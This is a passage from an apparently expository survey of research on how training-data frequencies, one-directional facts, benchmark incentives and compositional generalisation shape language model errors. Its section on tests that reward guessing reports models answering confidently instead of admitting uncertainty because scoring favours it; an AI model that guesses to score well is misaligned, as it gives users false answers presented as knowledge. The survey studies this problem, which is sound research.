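The results for shifts are hard to explain except by the frequencies of the training text. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and under 3 per cent with each of the other 22 shifts. Those three are the most common in C4, a large collection of web pages: 1 is the obvious textbook example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. Sorting numbers provides a control, because ascending and descending order are about equally common in C4, whereas alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally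 well both ways (82 and 80 per cent).

The effect of the answer's likelihood follows from Bayes' rule, which states that

P(answer | input) is proportional to P(input | answer) × P(answer)

If the model could decode perfectly, only one answer would fit the input and P(answer) would not matter. If it decodes imperfectly, the coded letters might favour "otters" over "others" by only four to one. If "others" is also a thousand times as likely in that sentence, it becomes the likelier answer by 250 to 1. One test sentence contained the phrase "collaborate with otters", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "others". Across many sentences altered in this way, both models produced the likelier word more often than the correct one. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the network carries out this multiplication, only that its errors look as if it did.

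*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a case in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when there were 30 and 17 per cent of the time when there were 29. The number 30 is more common in text than 29, and the size of the numbers does not explain the difference. Splitting words into fragments does not explain the errors either, since GPT-4 could spell 99.9 per cent of a sample of words that each formed a single fragment.

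Frequency does not predict the exact order of the scores. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 scored higher on shifts of 1 and 3. C4 is also only a stand-in for GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a rare task is harder for a language model than a common one, not that it is impossible.

### Reasoning models and later tests

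A year later, a newer model did much better on the rare tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of the experiment with o1, an OpenAI model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. It formed acronyms from second letters correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, and from first letters 100 per cent. When they made sorting harder by using lists in which every word began with "i", o1 again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also wrote a much longer chain of thought for second-letter acronyms, the rarer task, than for first-letter ones.

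The likelihood of the answer mattered more. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 92 per cent for the most likely messages to 47 per cent for the least likely. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this is because the model still generates text by predicting words, and because it may prefer chains of thought that end in a plausible answer.

*FreqBLiMP* (2026) finds a related effect in grammar. It tests models on pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and varies how rare the words are. On one of the worst-affected constructions, a kind of passive, seven models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability 80.4 per cent of the time with common words and 65.8 per cent with the rarest. The models may have learned how passives work without learning whether a particular rare verb can be passive.

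In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models averaged 0.96 on standard probability exercises and 0.59 on problems with counterintuitive answers. Scores generally fell less for models that reasoned before answering. People also find counterintuitive problems harder, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to unfamiliar wording.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares whole collections of training text. It reports on two models with 3.36 billion weights each, one trained on 60 billion fragments from the collection FineWeb-Edu and the other on 60 billion from DCLM. On a test of school science questions, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 73.65 and the DCLM model 70.20. Word frequencies in FineWeb-Edu also matched the test better. A predictor that used only those frequencies needed 11.19 bits per word, against 11.55 for one that used DCLM's. But FineWeb-Edu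 consists of web pages chosen for their educational value, so its model may have scored higher because the collection contains more science.

### Facts learned in one direction

Training text can state a fact often in one order and rarely in the other. Many pages about Tom Cruise mention his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but few start with her name and go on to his. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it those parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success.

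Since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text, the researchers ran a controlled experiment with invented people. They trained GPT-3 further on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 wordings of each fact, all in the same order. When asked questions in that order, such as who composed "Abyssal Melodies", the model gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time. When asked the reverse, such as who Uriah Hawthorne was, it gave the right description 0.1 per cent of the time. When the name came first in training, the model scored 50.0 per cent in the same order and zero in reverse, where it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

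Using larger models, more data or extra examples of other facts in both orders did not fix the failure to reverse a fact learned in one order. Yet a model can easily reverse the fact when the sentence is in its prompt, so the failure lies in how training stores the fact.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) argues that the training objective accounts for part of this. When Hawthorne's name comes before his music in a sentence, the loss includes a term for predicting the music from the name but none for predicting the name from the music, so gradient descent does not directly train the model to make the second prediction. Word2vec does not have this problem because its table of word pairs contains the same count in both directions.

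More text would solve the problem only if it stated every fact in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that most names are rare under Zipf's law, so the problem persists even with trillions of tokens. They trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. These models did better on standard tasks than standard models trained on the same text, and far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

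The curse is also narrower than it first appeared. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that models can often answer the reversed question when it is multiple choice, with both the name and the description in the prompt, but only if the training text put the name before the description. Models seem to recall such facts by starting from a name.

Models that do not write from left to right are less prone to this problem. In 2025, Shen Nie and colleagues trained a diffusion language model, which fills in missing words in any order, and it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at supplying the line before a given line of a poem. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) studies training in both directions. For left-to-right models, the practical remedies are to put the relevant text in the prompt or to add text in the missing order to the training data.

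### Why models invent facts

A fact may also be missing from the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. The paper's explanation compares producing true statements with a seemingly easier task, judging whether a given statement is true.

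Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, and suppose that the training text contains no errors. In the judging test, half the statements come from the training distribution and half are picked at random from E. Any language model can take this test by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E.

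Each kind of mistake on the test has a cost when the model writes. If it accepts a false statement, it must also produce that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. If it rejects true statements, some of the real text falls below the threshold. A well-calibrated model puts as much of its own probability below the threshold as real text does. The valid statements there can hold only a little of it, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must be on false ones. Adding the two costs gives

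error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated in this sense. Training on next words pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. A model that judged birthdays no better than a coin flip would have an error rate of 1/2 on the test, so nearly every birthday it wrote would be wrong.

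For arbitrary facts, the theory also predicts an error rate. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of birthdays, and 2,000 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. A statement picked at random then has a 2,000/10,000, or 20 per cent, chance of concerning someone whose birthday is missing from the other 9,999. A new question drawn in the same way therefore has about a 20 per cent chance of concerning someone whose birthday is not in the text. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. No pattern links people to their birthdays, so for these people the model can only guess among 365 dates, and it should be wrong on about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9 per cent, of all questions.

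The number of facts that occur only once in the training text therefore gives an estimate of how many are missing from it. A model could remember every birthday it had read and still make errors about the missing ones. By the same reasoning, models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because every capital occurs many times.

The proved version is weaker for small collections. With N statements, of which a share s occur once, and |E| = 364 wrong dates for each person, the error rate is, with 99 per cent probability, at least

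s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For N = 10,000, the third term is 0.90, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate, and 20 per cent is only an estimate. With 100 million statements and the same share, the term is 0.015 and the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18 per cent. An earlier theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) did not account for prompts or for answers such as "I don't know".

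Errors also have causes other than missing facts. A model from the 1980s that predicted each word from the two before it could not tell whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because it used only the words "out of". If half of such sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Kalai and colleagues put failures at counting letters in the same group.

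*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) addresses errors that the birthday theorem does not cover because the prompt contains the information the model needs. It models a choice between two candidate answers. The one that occurs more often with that kind of question in the training text can be chosen even when the prompt supports the other. On this account, a question about a story set in Paris, Texas, might get an answer that fits Paris, France.

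### Tests that reward guessing

The theorem applies to calibrated models that have had only next-word training. Later training could in principle produce a model that answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, and the theorem would not apply to that model. Kalai and colleagues attribute continued guessing to the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit. When "I don't know" earns no credit, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores slightly better on average.

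They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points for a model that is 80 per cent sure, and 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 for one that is 60 per cent sure. The expected score is positive only when the model is more than 75 per cent sure.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It compared each model with a more cautious version that answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the cautious version made fewer errors but also had lower accuracy, so a developer who cared about the ranking would reject it. When the scoring rule was included with the questions, the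 cautious version scored higher at every penalty for wrong answers. All four original models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

This supports the claim that ordinary scoring hides the value of caution. It does not show that scoring caused the models to guess. To show that, researchers would have to train two similar models towards different tests. The theory also sorts answers into right, wrong and "I don't know", although a biography can contain one small error or ten serious ones. Searching the web reduces made-up answers, but a model that searches and finds nothing still scores better by guessing.

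By late 2026 leading models differed widely in how often they guessed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put the figure at 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. Missing facts alone can't explain this range, since each figure covers only questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Choices in later training probably explain much of it, which fits the argument about incentives.

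The figure is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. A model that answered 80 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 59 per cent of the rest would give about 12 wrong answers. One that answered 40 correctly and guessed wrongly on 4 per cent of the rest would give two or three, but would leave about 58 unanswered.

### Shortcuts in language tests

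Frequencies within a small labelled dataset can mislead a model too. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. When the two share most of their words, the first usually does imply the second, so counting shared words works well on ordinary tests. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS with many pairs on which this strategy fails. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" contains every word of "The judge thanked the lawyer" but does not imply it.

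HANS also covers two narrower shortcuts. One is to assume that a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words, so that "The singer near the guards slept" would imply "The guards slept". The other is to assume that a sentence implies any complete grammatical part of it, so that "If the pilot left, the crew waited" would imply "The pilot left". BERT, one of the best models of the time, and other models trained on MNLI, a standard inference dataset, did very poorly on HANS.

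Later work found that the outcome depended partly on chance. McCoy and two colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, differing only in random choices. All scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary MNLI questions. On HANS pairs that swap who did what to whom, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", they scored anywhere from 0 to 66.2 per cent. The ordinary questions did not reveal these differences because the training data allowed both the shortcut and something closer to the rule.

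Lifu Tu and colleagues reported in 2020 that pretrained models overcome such shortcuts by learning from the minority of training examples that contradict them. When those examples are scarce, pretrained models do as badly as models trained from scratch. Developers now seldom report HANS scores for their newest models, and much of the research on shortcuts has moved to pretraining text.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, followed one such shortcut through training. They asked small models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Picking the more familiar name is generally a useful guess, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often. It gives the wrong answer here, because France occurs about 211 million times in the text they used and Brazil about 67 million times.

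At regular points in training, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the answers to see whether name frequency, position in the question or true size predicted them best. Frequency was the best predictor at first, and its influence peaked after about 200 training steps. The models then favoured the country named first, or last, in the question, and only later chose by size. They reached this last stage only if the training text contained enough worked comparisons. When comparisons made up 0.01 per cent of the text, the models kept choosing by position, and at 1 per cent they went straight from frequency to the right answer.

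The link between frequency and behaviour is causal. When Chan and colleagues trained models on text selected so that all countries occurred about equally often, the early preference for familiar names weakened and the models learned the task faster. The stages came in the same order in OLMo-2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion weights, although not every stage appeared in every task. In the small models trained on ordinary text, accuracy was still higher at the end of training when the right answer was the more frequent name.

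### What the account predicts

The account makes several predictions about a model before anyone tests it. Of two equally complicated tasks, the one that is rarer in the training text should be harder, and wrong answers should drift towards common phrases. Facts written in only one order should be hard to recall in the other. A base model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of those facts that occur only once in the training text. In the work on comparing countries, researchers used experiments on small models to correctly predict the order in which much larger ones would learn.

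The frequencies of the training text do not predict how large an effect will be. For example, they do not predict the figure of 13 per cent for shuffled messages, or how far training in reasoning will close a gap.

Even a small model's preferences depend on more than how often each form appears in its training text. English speakers say "donate money to the museum" but avoid "donate the museum money", perhaps because they so often hear the usual wording instead. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tested this by training GPT-2 further on verbs of this kind. Tripling the frequency of the usual wording strengthened the model's avoidance of the unusual one by 0.73 on the paper's scale, while tripling the frequency of the unusual wording weakened it by only 0.29. If the model merely tracked how often each form occurred, the two changes should have been equal in size.

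Mathematical results from 2026 are stronger evidence against treating models as frequency tables. OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new. A table of past text could not contain a construction that nobody had written down. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

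These successes are compatible with the claim that unlikely answers are harder. If a system has a one in a thousand chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it will almost certainly find one in 10,000 attempts, and a proof checker can discard the failures. The system can also reach an unlikely conclusion through steps that are each fairly likely. Neither method helps with a birthday missing from the training text, because nothing else the model has learned implies the date.

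## Combining familiar words and rules in new ways

A reader can usually work out what a new sentence means from its words and the rules for combining them. Researchers call this ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts compositional generalisation, and they have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks have it.

### "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John"

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity. A traveller with a phrase book may know one of the two sentences and not the other, but native speakers do not have such gaps.

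Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that thoughts have parts. If a mind stores "John loves Mary" as loves(John, Mary), with a rule that accepts any two names, the same rule also produces loves(Mary, John). A network doesn't need such parts. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could store them as four unrelated items and make no mistakes, but this would not explain why every speaker knows all four instead of three. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, for instance by imitating a symbol-processing computer, but they denied that networks explain why minds are systematic.

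Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that the argument proves too much, because as stated it also rules out networks that imitate a symbol processor. He traced the mistake to the assumption that each concept always occupies the same place in the network. If it did, switching on the units for "John", "loves" and "Mary" would give the same pattern in either order. Paul Smolensky avoided this by multiplying each word's vector by a vector for its role. Let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let the roles of lover and loved also be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying every entry of a word by every entry of its role gives a small table, and adding the two tables gives

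John loves Mary: rows (1, 0) and (0, 1)
Mary loves John: rows (0, 1) and (1, 0)

Adding the plain word vectors gives (1, 1) both times.

Smolensky agreed that systematicity comes almost automatically with symbols but takes ingenuity to achieve in a network. But *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an argument by Kenneth Aizawa that a machine can compute with the symbols "John", "Mary" and "loves" and still lack systematicity, because systematicity depends on the machine's program. In a network it depends on the trained weights, which researchers can test.

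### Jumping twice

Lake and Baroni (2017) built such a test, SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Its 20,910 commands use 13 words, and each command stands for one sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turn left, then jump. "Jump around right" means turn right and jump, four times. Lake and Baroni trained 180 designs of recurrent network and tested them on commands they had kept out of training in different ways.

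| Commands held back for testing | Best network for that test | Network that did best overall |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| All those that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| All combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% | 0.08% |

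On the random split, the network that did best overall still scored about 93 per cent after training on 4 per cent of the commands. Nearly every part of a test command had occurred in some training command, so the network could succeed by recombining those parts.

The difference in results between "turn left" and "jump" is more surprising, because both commands appeared only alone in training. But the action of turning left also occurs in the answers to "walk left" and many other commands, so the network was trained to use it in combinations. The action of jumping occurred in only one answer, so nothing in training indicated that "jump" should be treated like the other verbs. After training, the network's representations of "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", with a similarity of 0.15.

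When Lake and Baroni added 8 combinations with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3 per cent, and with 32 it reached 88.4 per cent. A learner that had found the rule for "twice" would not need 32 examples with "jump". One network also correctly handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter command "jump right and turn left".

The longer commands combine this problem with length generalisation. Telling the best network how many actions to produce raised its score from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent, so some of the errors came from stopping too soon.

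Lake and Baroni found the same weakness in a small English–French translator. They added "I am daxy" to its training text 1,000 times, with an invented French translation. It then translated only one of eight simple variations correctly, "he is daxy", and failed on others such as "you are daxy". It translated all eight correctly with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in the training text.

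*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes later work in which convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, did better than recurrent ones. The convolutional networks still made unsystematic errors, so they had not fully learned any of the rules.

### New words and new structures

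*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences closer to real English than SCAN's commands. A model reads a sentence and writes its meaning as a logical formula. Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96 to 99 per cent on new sentences of the same kind as the training sentences, but only 16 to 35 per cent on sentences that combined familiar parts in new ways.

In most of the 21 kinds of new combination, a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it has not appeared before. The hardest kinds require a new structure. For example, "the cake on the plate" might appear in training sentences only as the object of a verb, but in a test sentence as the subject. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares putting familiar words into familiar structures to filling in a fixed template, and argues that handling new structures requires models with sentence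 structure built in.

Some of the difficulty of COGS came from its answer format. COGS numbers each thing in the formula by the position of its word in the sentence, so a long phrase at the start changes the numbers of everything after it, though the numbering doesn't affect the meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) reports that three such incidental details strongly affect scores. With equivalent formulas in a different format, ordinary networks began to succeed on sentences that had looked impossible for them, though the revised test was still hard.

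### Solving the tests by prompting

In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google got much better results from a large pretrained code model from OpenAI by giving it just 14 worked examples. Some showed how to split a SCAN command into shorter ones, and others showed how to translate the short commands in order, reusing earlier answers. The model scored at least 99 per cent on every division of SCAN into training and test data, including the one that tests longer commands. When the examples showed worked reasoning but did not split the commands, it scored 16 per cent on the longer ones.

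This result shows that a pretrained transformer can apply a rule from its prompt to combinations that the prompt does not contain. It does not show that the model would have found the rules by itself, because the researchers supplied the method of splitting. "Jump" is also no longer a new verb for a model trained on much of the internet, and SCAN's commands had been on the web for years.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer to combine familiar words and rules in new ways, without using internet text. Each training input contained examples from a miniature language of invented words, followed by a question. For example, if "dax" means a red disc, "dax blicket" three red discs and "kiki" a blue disc, then "kiki blicket" should mean three blue discs. The languages changed constantly, so the network could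 not memorise them and had to work out the rules from the examples in its input. Its weights did not change during the test. People who saw similar examples followed the rules in 80.7 per cent of their answers, and Lake and Baroni reported that the best version of the network was perfectly systematic.

Goodale and Mascarenhas retested that version with new questions in the same test language. On 100 randomly generated questions, each tried with every assignment of words to colours, the network was always right on 51 and always wrong on 25. One question combined the language's three rules, which repeat a colour three times, surround one colour with another, and swap two phrases. The network answered it correctly 62 per cent of the time when green was the colour that had appeared only on its own, and 16 per cent when yellow was.

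It also failed to learn rules just outside its training. It could learn a word that means "repeat" any number of times from two to eight, but not one that means "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn those, though it had seen rules of length three and five. They expect that people would have no trouble with this, but have not tested them. Lake and Baroni had themselves reported that their method solved SCAN's "jump" split but got every answer wrong on SCAN's longer commands and on the three kinds of new structure in COGS.

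In 2026, SCAN and COGS are still useful for comparing networks trained from scratch, since they show which rules a network learns unaided with a given architecture and training method. They are of little use for ranking large pretrained models. The harder cases now are new rules in invented languages and new sentence structures. GPT-4 scored 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's invented languages in 2023, but that figure is a poor guide to current models, which combine known ideas in new mathematical proofs. Even so, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) is subtitled "Still No Human-like Systematic Compositionality in Neural Networks". Goodale and Mascarenhas would say that even a perfect score leaves the original question open, because it does not explain why the errors are absent.

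### One missing pair

Theorists have tried to work out when a new combination should succeed. The smallest case has two colours, two shapes and one missing pair. A model sees a number for each of three objects:

| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 3 |
| Blue | 4 | ? |

If each number is a colour effect plus a shape effect, the missing one follows. Add the blue circle and the red square, which together contain one of each part, and subtract the red circle:

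(blue + circle) + (red + square) − (red + circle) = blue + square
4 + 3 − 5 = 2

The model does not need to know the separate effects.

Suppose the label is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and the rule is exclusive-or, so an object is a "yes" if it is blue or square, but not both. The red circle is −1, and the red square and blue circle are both +1. The sum gives 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3 for the blue square, a strong "yes", but the right answer is "no". More copies of the three objects would not help, because these objects fit the rule "blue or square or both" equally well. A learner can get the blue square right only if something other than the data makes it prefer exclusive-or.

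*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) proves a general version of this for models with fixed features, such as very wide networks in lazy training. The proof assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. Such a model can use one feature for each part and one for each combination of parts, so it can fit any training set, including exclusive-or on all four objects. But its answer on a new input is a sum of values for the parts and combinations that occurred in training. The blue square did not occur in training, so the model can only add the values for "blue" and "square".

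Adding features for pairs can even spoil a model's answers to problems that it would solve with features for the parts alone. In the table of numbers, gradient descent from zero finds the weights with the smallest norm. With features for parts only, the model's answer for the blue square is 2. If it also has pair features of the same size, they store some of each training answer, and that portion does not carry over to new pairs. The answer falls to 11/7, or about 1.57. With pair features three times as large, it falls to 0.56, and the model is close to a lookup table. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

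They tested the idea on the task of adding two hidden numbers from −4 to 4. Their formula predicts that answers on new pairs will be two thirds of the correct sum if training contains only pairs in which one number is 0 and, by their measure, each number alone makes up 40 per cent of the representation and the combination of the two makes up the other 20. The model would then give 3 + 1 as about 2.7. Image networks that had to add numbers represented by pictures of digits or objects also gave answers that were too small by a roughly constant factor, and the factor came closer to 1 with more training pairs, as the theory predicts.

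Models can generalize further when inputs have three parts. Suppose the parts are two features of an object and a context that determines which feature to judge it by. The model can succeed on new pairs of features by adding up the values it learned for each feature in each context. But when the training set left out a large group of feature pairs, the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers. Image networks relied on that shortcut and did worse than chance on the missing pairs.

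The theorem does not apply to networks whose features change during training. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on all four input pairs of exclusive-or, plus an extra input that also revealed the answer. The network used the extra input when that input's signal was strong and exclusive-or when the signal was weak, and it switched at about the point where exclusive-or became faster to learn. A network that learns features can therefore find the rule, but because training included every pair, the experiment does not show how the network would handle a pair it had not seen.

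Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test language models, leaving that to future work. Fine-tuning seems the best setting for such a test, since a pretrained model's features may hardly change as it is fine-tuned.

### Which combinations training must include

When the answer is the sum of a colour effect and a shape effect, we can also work out which training pairs are enough to predict the rest. We draw a dot for each colour and each shape, and a line between a colour and a shape if training contains that pair. The model can predict a missing pair exactly when a path of lines connects its two dots. With ten colours and ten shapes, 19 well-chosen pairs connect all 20 dots and so determine the other 81 pairs. But if red and blue occur only with circles and squares, and green and yellow only with stars and triangles, no number of examples will determine the answer for a green circle. Adding 1 to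 the effects of green and yellow and subtracting 1 from those of stars and triangles changes that answer but none of the training answers.

Simon Schug and colleagues proved a related result in 2024 for networks that combine modules by multiplication. A student network can recover a teacher network's modules without training on every combination of them, if the training tasks use every module and link them together. Their experiments used small networks, not language models.

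By this standard, SCAN's "jump" split contains enough data. "Jump" occurs without a modifier, as do "walk" and "run", which also occur with all the modifiers, so a path connects "jump" to "twice". A learner restricted to combining verbs and modifiers by a fixed rule would get every case right. The recurrent networks could treat "jump" as a special case, and they did. Coverage guarantees success only if the learner's design already limits how the parts combine.

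### Functions built from small parts

Tomaso Poggio and colleagues argue that deep networks are suited to combinations because most useful functions are compositionally sparse. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo et al., 2025), which Poggio co-wrote, defines a compositionally sparse function as one that can be computed in stages by a modest number of small functions, each taking only a few inputs. For example, one can find the parity of eight bits by comparing the bits in pairs, then the four results in pairs, then the last two. This takes seven steps with two inputs each.

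A deep network can copy this arrangement. To approximate a function of d inputs to within ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^−d weights, while a deep network that copies the stages needs on the order of d × ε^−2. Ignoring constant factors, for ten inputs and an error of 0.1, the network with one hidden layer may need ten billion weights, while the deep network needs a thousand.

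Danhofer and colleagues also prove that every function an ordinary algorithm can compute in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. The theory therefore applies widely but explains less, because the property hardly separates the tasks that networks learn from those they fail at. SCAN is compositionally sparse too. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) gives the motion of a mass pulled by several others as an exception. But each pull involves only two masses, and a computer can add the pulls two at a time, so a step-by-step simulation also seems to fit the definition.

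A network that can represent the stages may still not learn them. If one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as modern cryptography assumes, then no efficient method can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. Danhofer and colleagues point to easier cases. With inputs of +1 and −1, a network can learn a target such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ in steps, because x₁ by itself predicts part of the answer and each term helps to find the next. The term x₁x₂x₃ alone is a parity problem, which has no such first step.

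Training data can also supply the stages directly. If a learner sees examples of every small function, it can learn each one and chain them together. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that written reasoning works for this reason, since text from the internet often contains intermediate steps. As evidence, they cite Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". This is one traced example of a model working in stages, and it does not test whether sparsity explains which tasks models learn.

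### Combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, study a model's skills without examining what happens inside the network. They assume that understanding a passage requires several skills, such as working out what "they" refers to or knowing what a permit is, and that these skills are drawn at random from a large set. A model's competence at a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly about passages that require that skill. They also assume that mistakes on these questions fall in step with the avoidable part of the loss, whose decline is described by scaling laws.

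Suppose the model makes a mistake on 5 per cent of passages. If we join the passages in random pairs, at most 10 per cent of the pairs contain a mistake. If each passage needs eight skills, each pair needs 16, which we can treat as eight random pairs of skills. The theory therefore gives the same guarantee for pairs of skills when 5 per cent of passages contain a mistake as it gives for single skills when 10 per cent do. Random mixing matters because it keeps the mistakes from concentrating on many skills at once.

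Arora and Goyal estimate that using ten times as many weights and ten times as much text roughly halves the avoidable loss. After one such increase, a model should handle pairs of skills as well as it once handled single skills. After two, it should handle sets of four that well. Ten thousand skills form about 50 million pairs and 400 trillion sets of four, far more than training text could cover, so Arora and Goyal conclude that the model must succeed on many combinations it has never seen.

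Arora and other colleagues tested this on language models with Skill-Mix, in which a model must write a short text using a random set of skills, such as a metaphor and a certain type of faulty argument. Small models struggled with three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) reports that models with 7 and 13 billion weights got better at combining four and five skills after further training on texts that combined only two or three. Both results agree with the theory, but neither tests its predicted rate of improvement.

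The theory's guarantee is an average over combinations drawn the same way as those in the training text. It makes no prediction about combinations that the text systematically leaves out, such as "jump twice", which is missing from SCAN's training set.

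## The dispute over whether a general theory is possible

The theory of skill combinations predicts an average, as scaling laws and generalisation bounds do, but not which combinations will fail. Researchers disagree about whether such predictions can be developed into a general theory of deep learning, and about whether that theory would be worth having.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues made the case for a general theory in April 2026 and revised it in November. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics" because it would describe training much as classical mechanics describes motion, with the gradient acting as a force on the weights as they move through space. The theory would predict overall quantities for a typical training run, such as the loss and the broad structure of the trained weights and internal representations. Classical learning theory, by contrast,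 mostly proves worst-case guarantees.

Physicists often have to infer a system's equations from observations. Engineers write the equations of training themselves, and they can record every weight and gradient along the way. Training is hard to predict only because so many parts interact. Simon and colleagues cite five kinds of evidence that a theory is nevertheless taking shape:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as those without bent curves.
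- Networks become easier to describe as their width or depth approaches infinity.
- Simple formulas fit some overall measurements, including the test loss and the sharpness.
- Researchers can separate the effects of some training settings from everything else, as μP does for learning rate and width.
- Networks with different designs or data often end up alike, to the point that two kinds of image generator produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

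They concede that the last of these depends on how one measures similarity.

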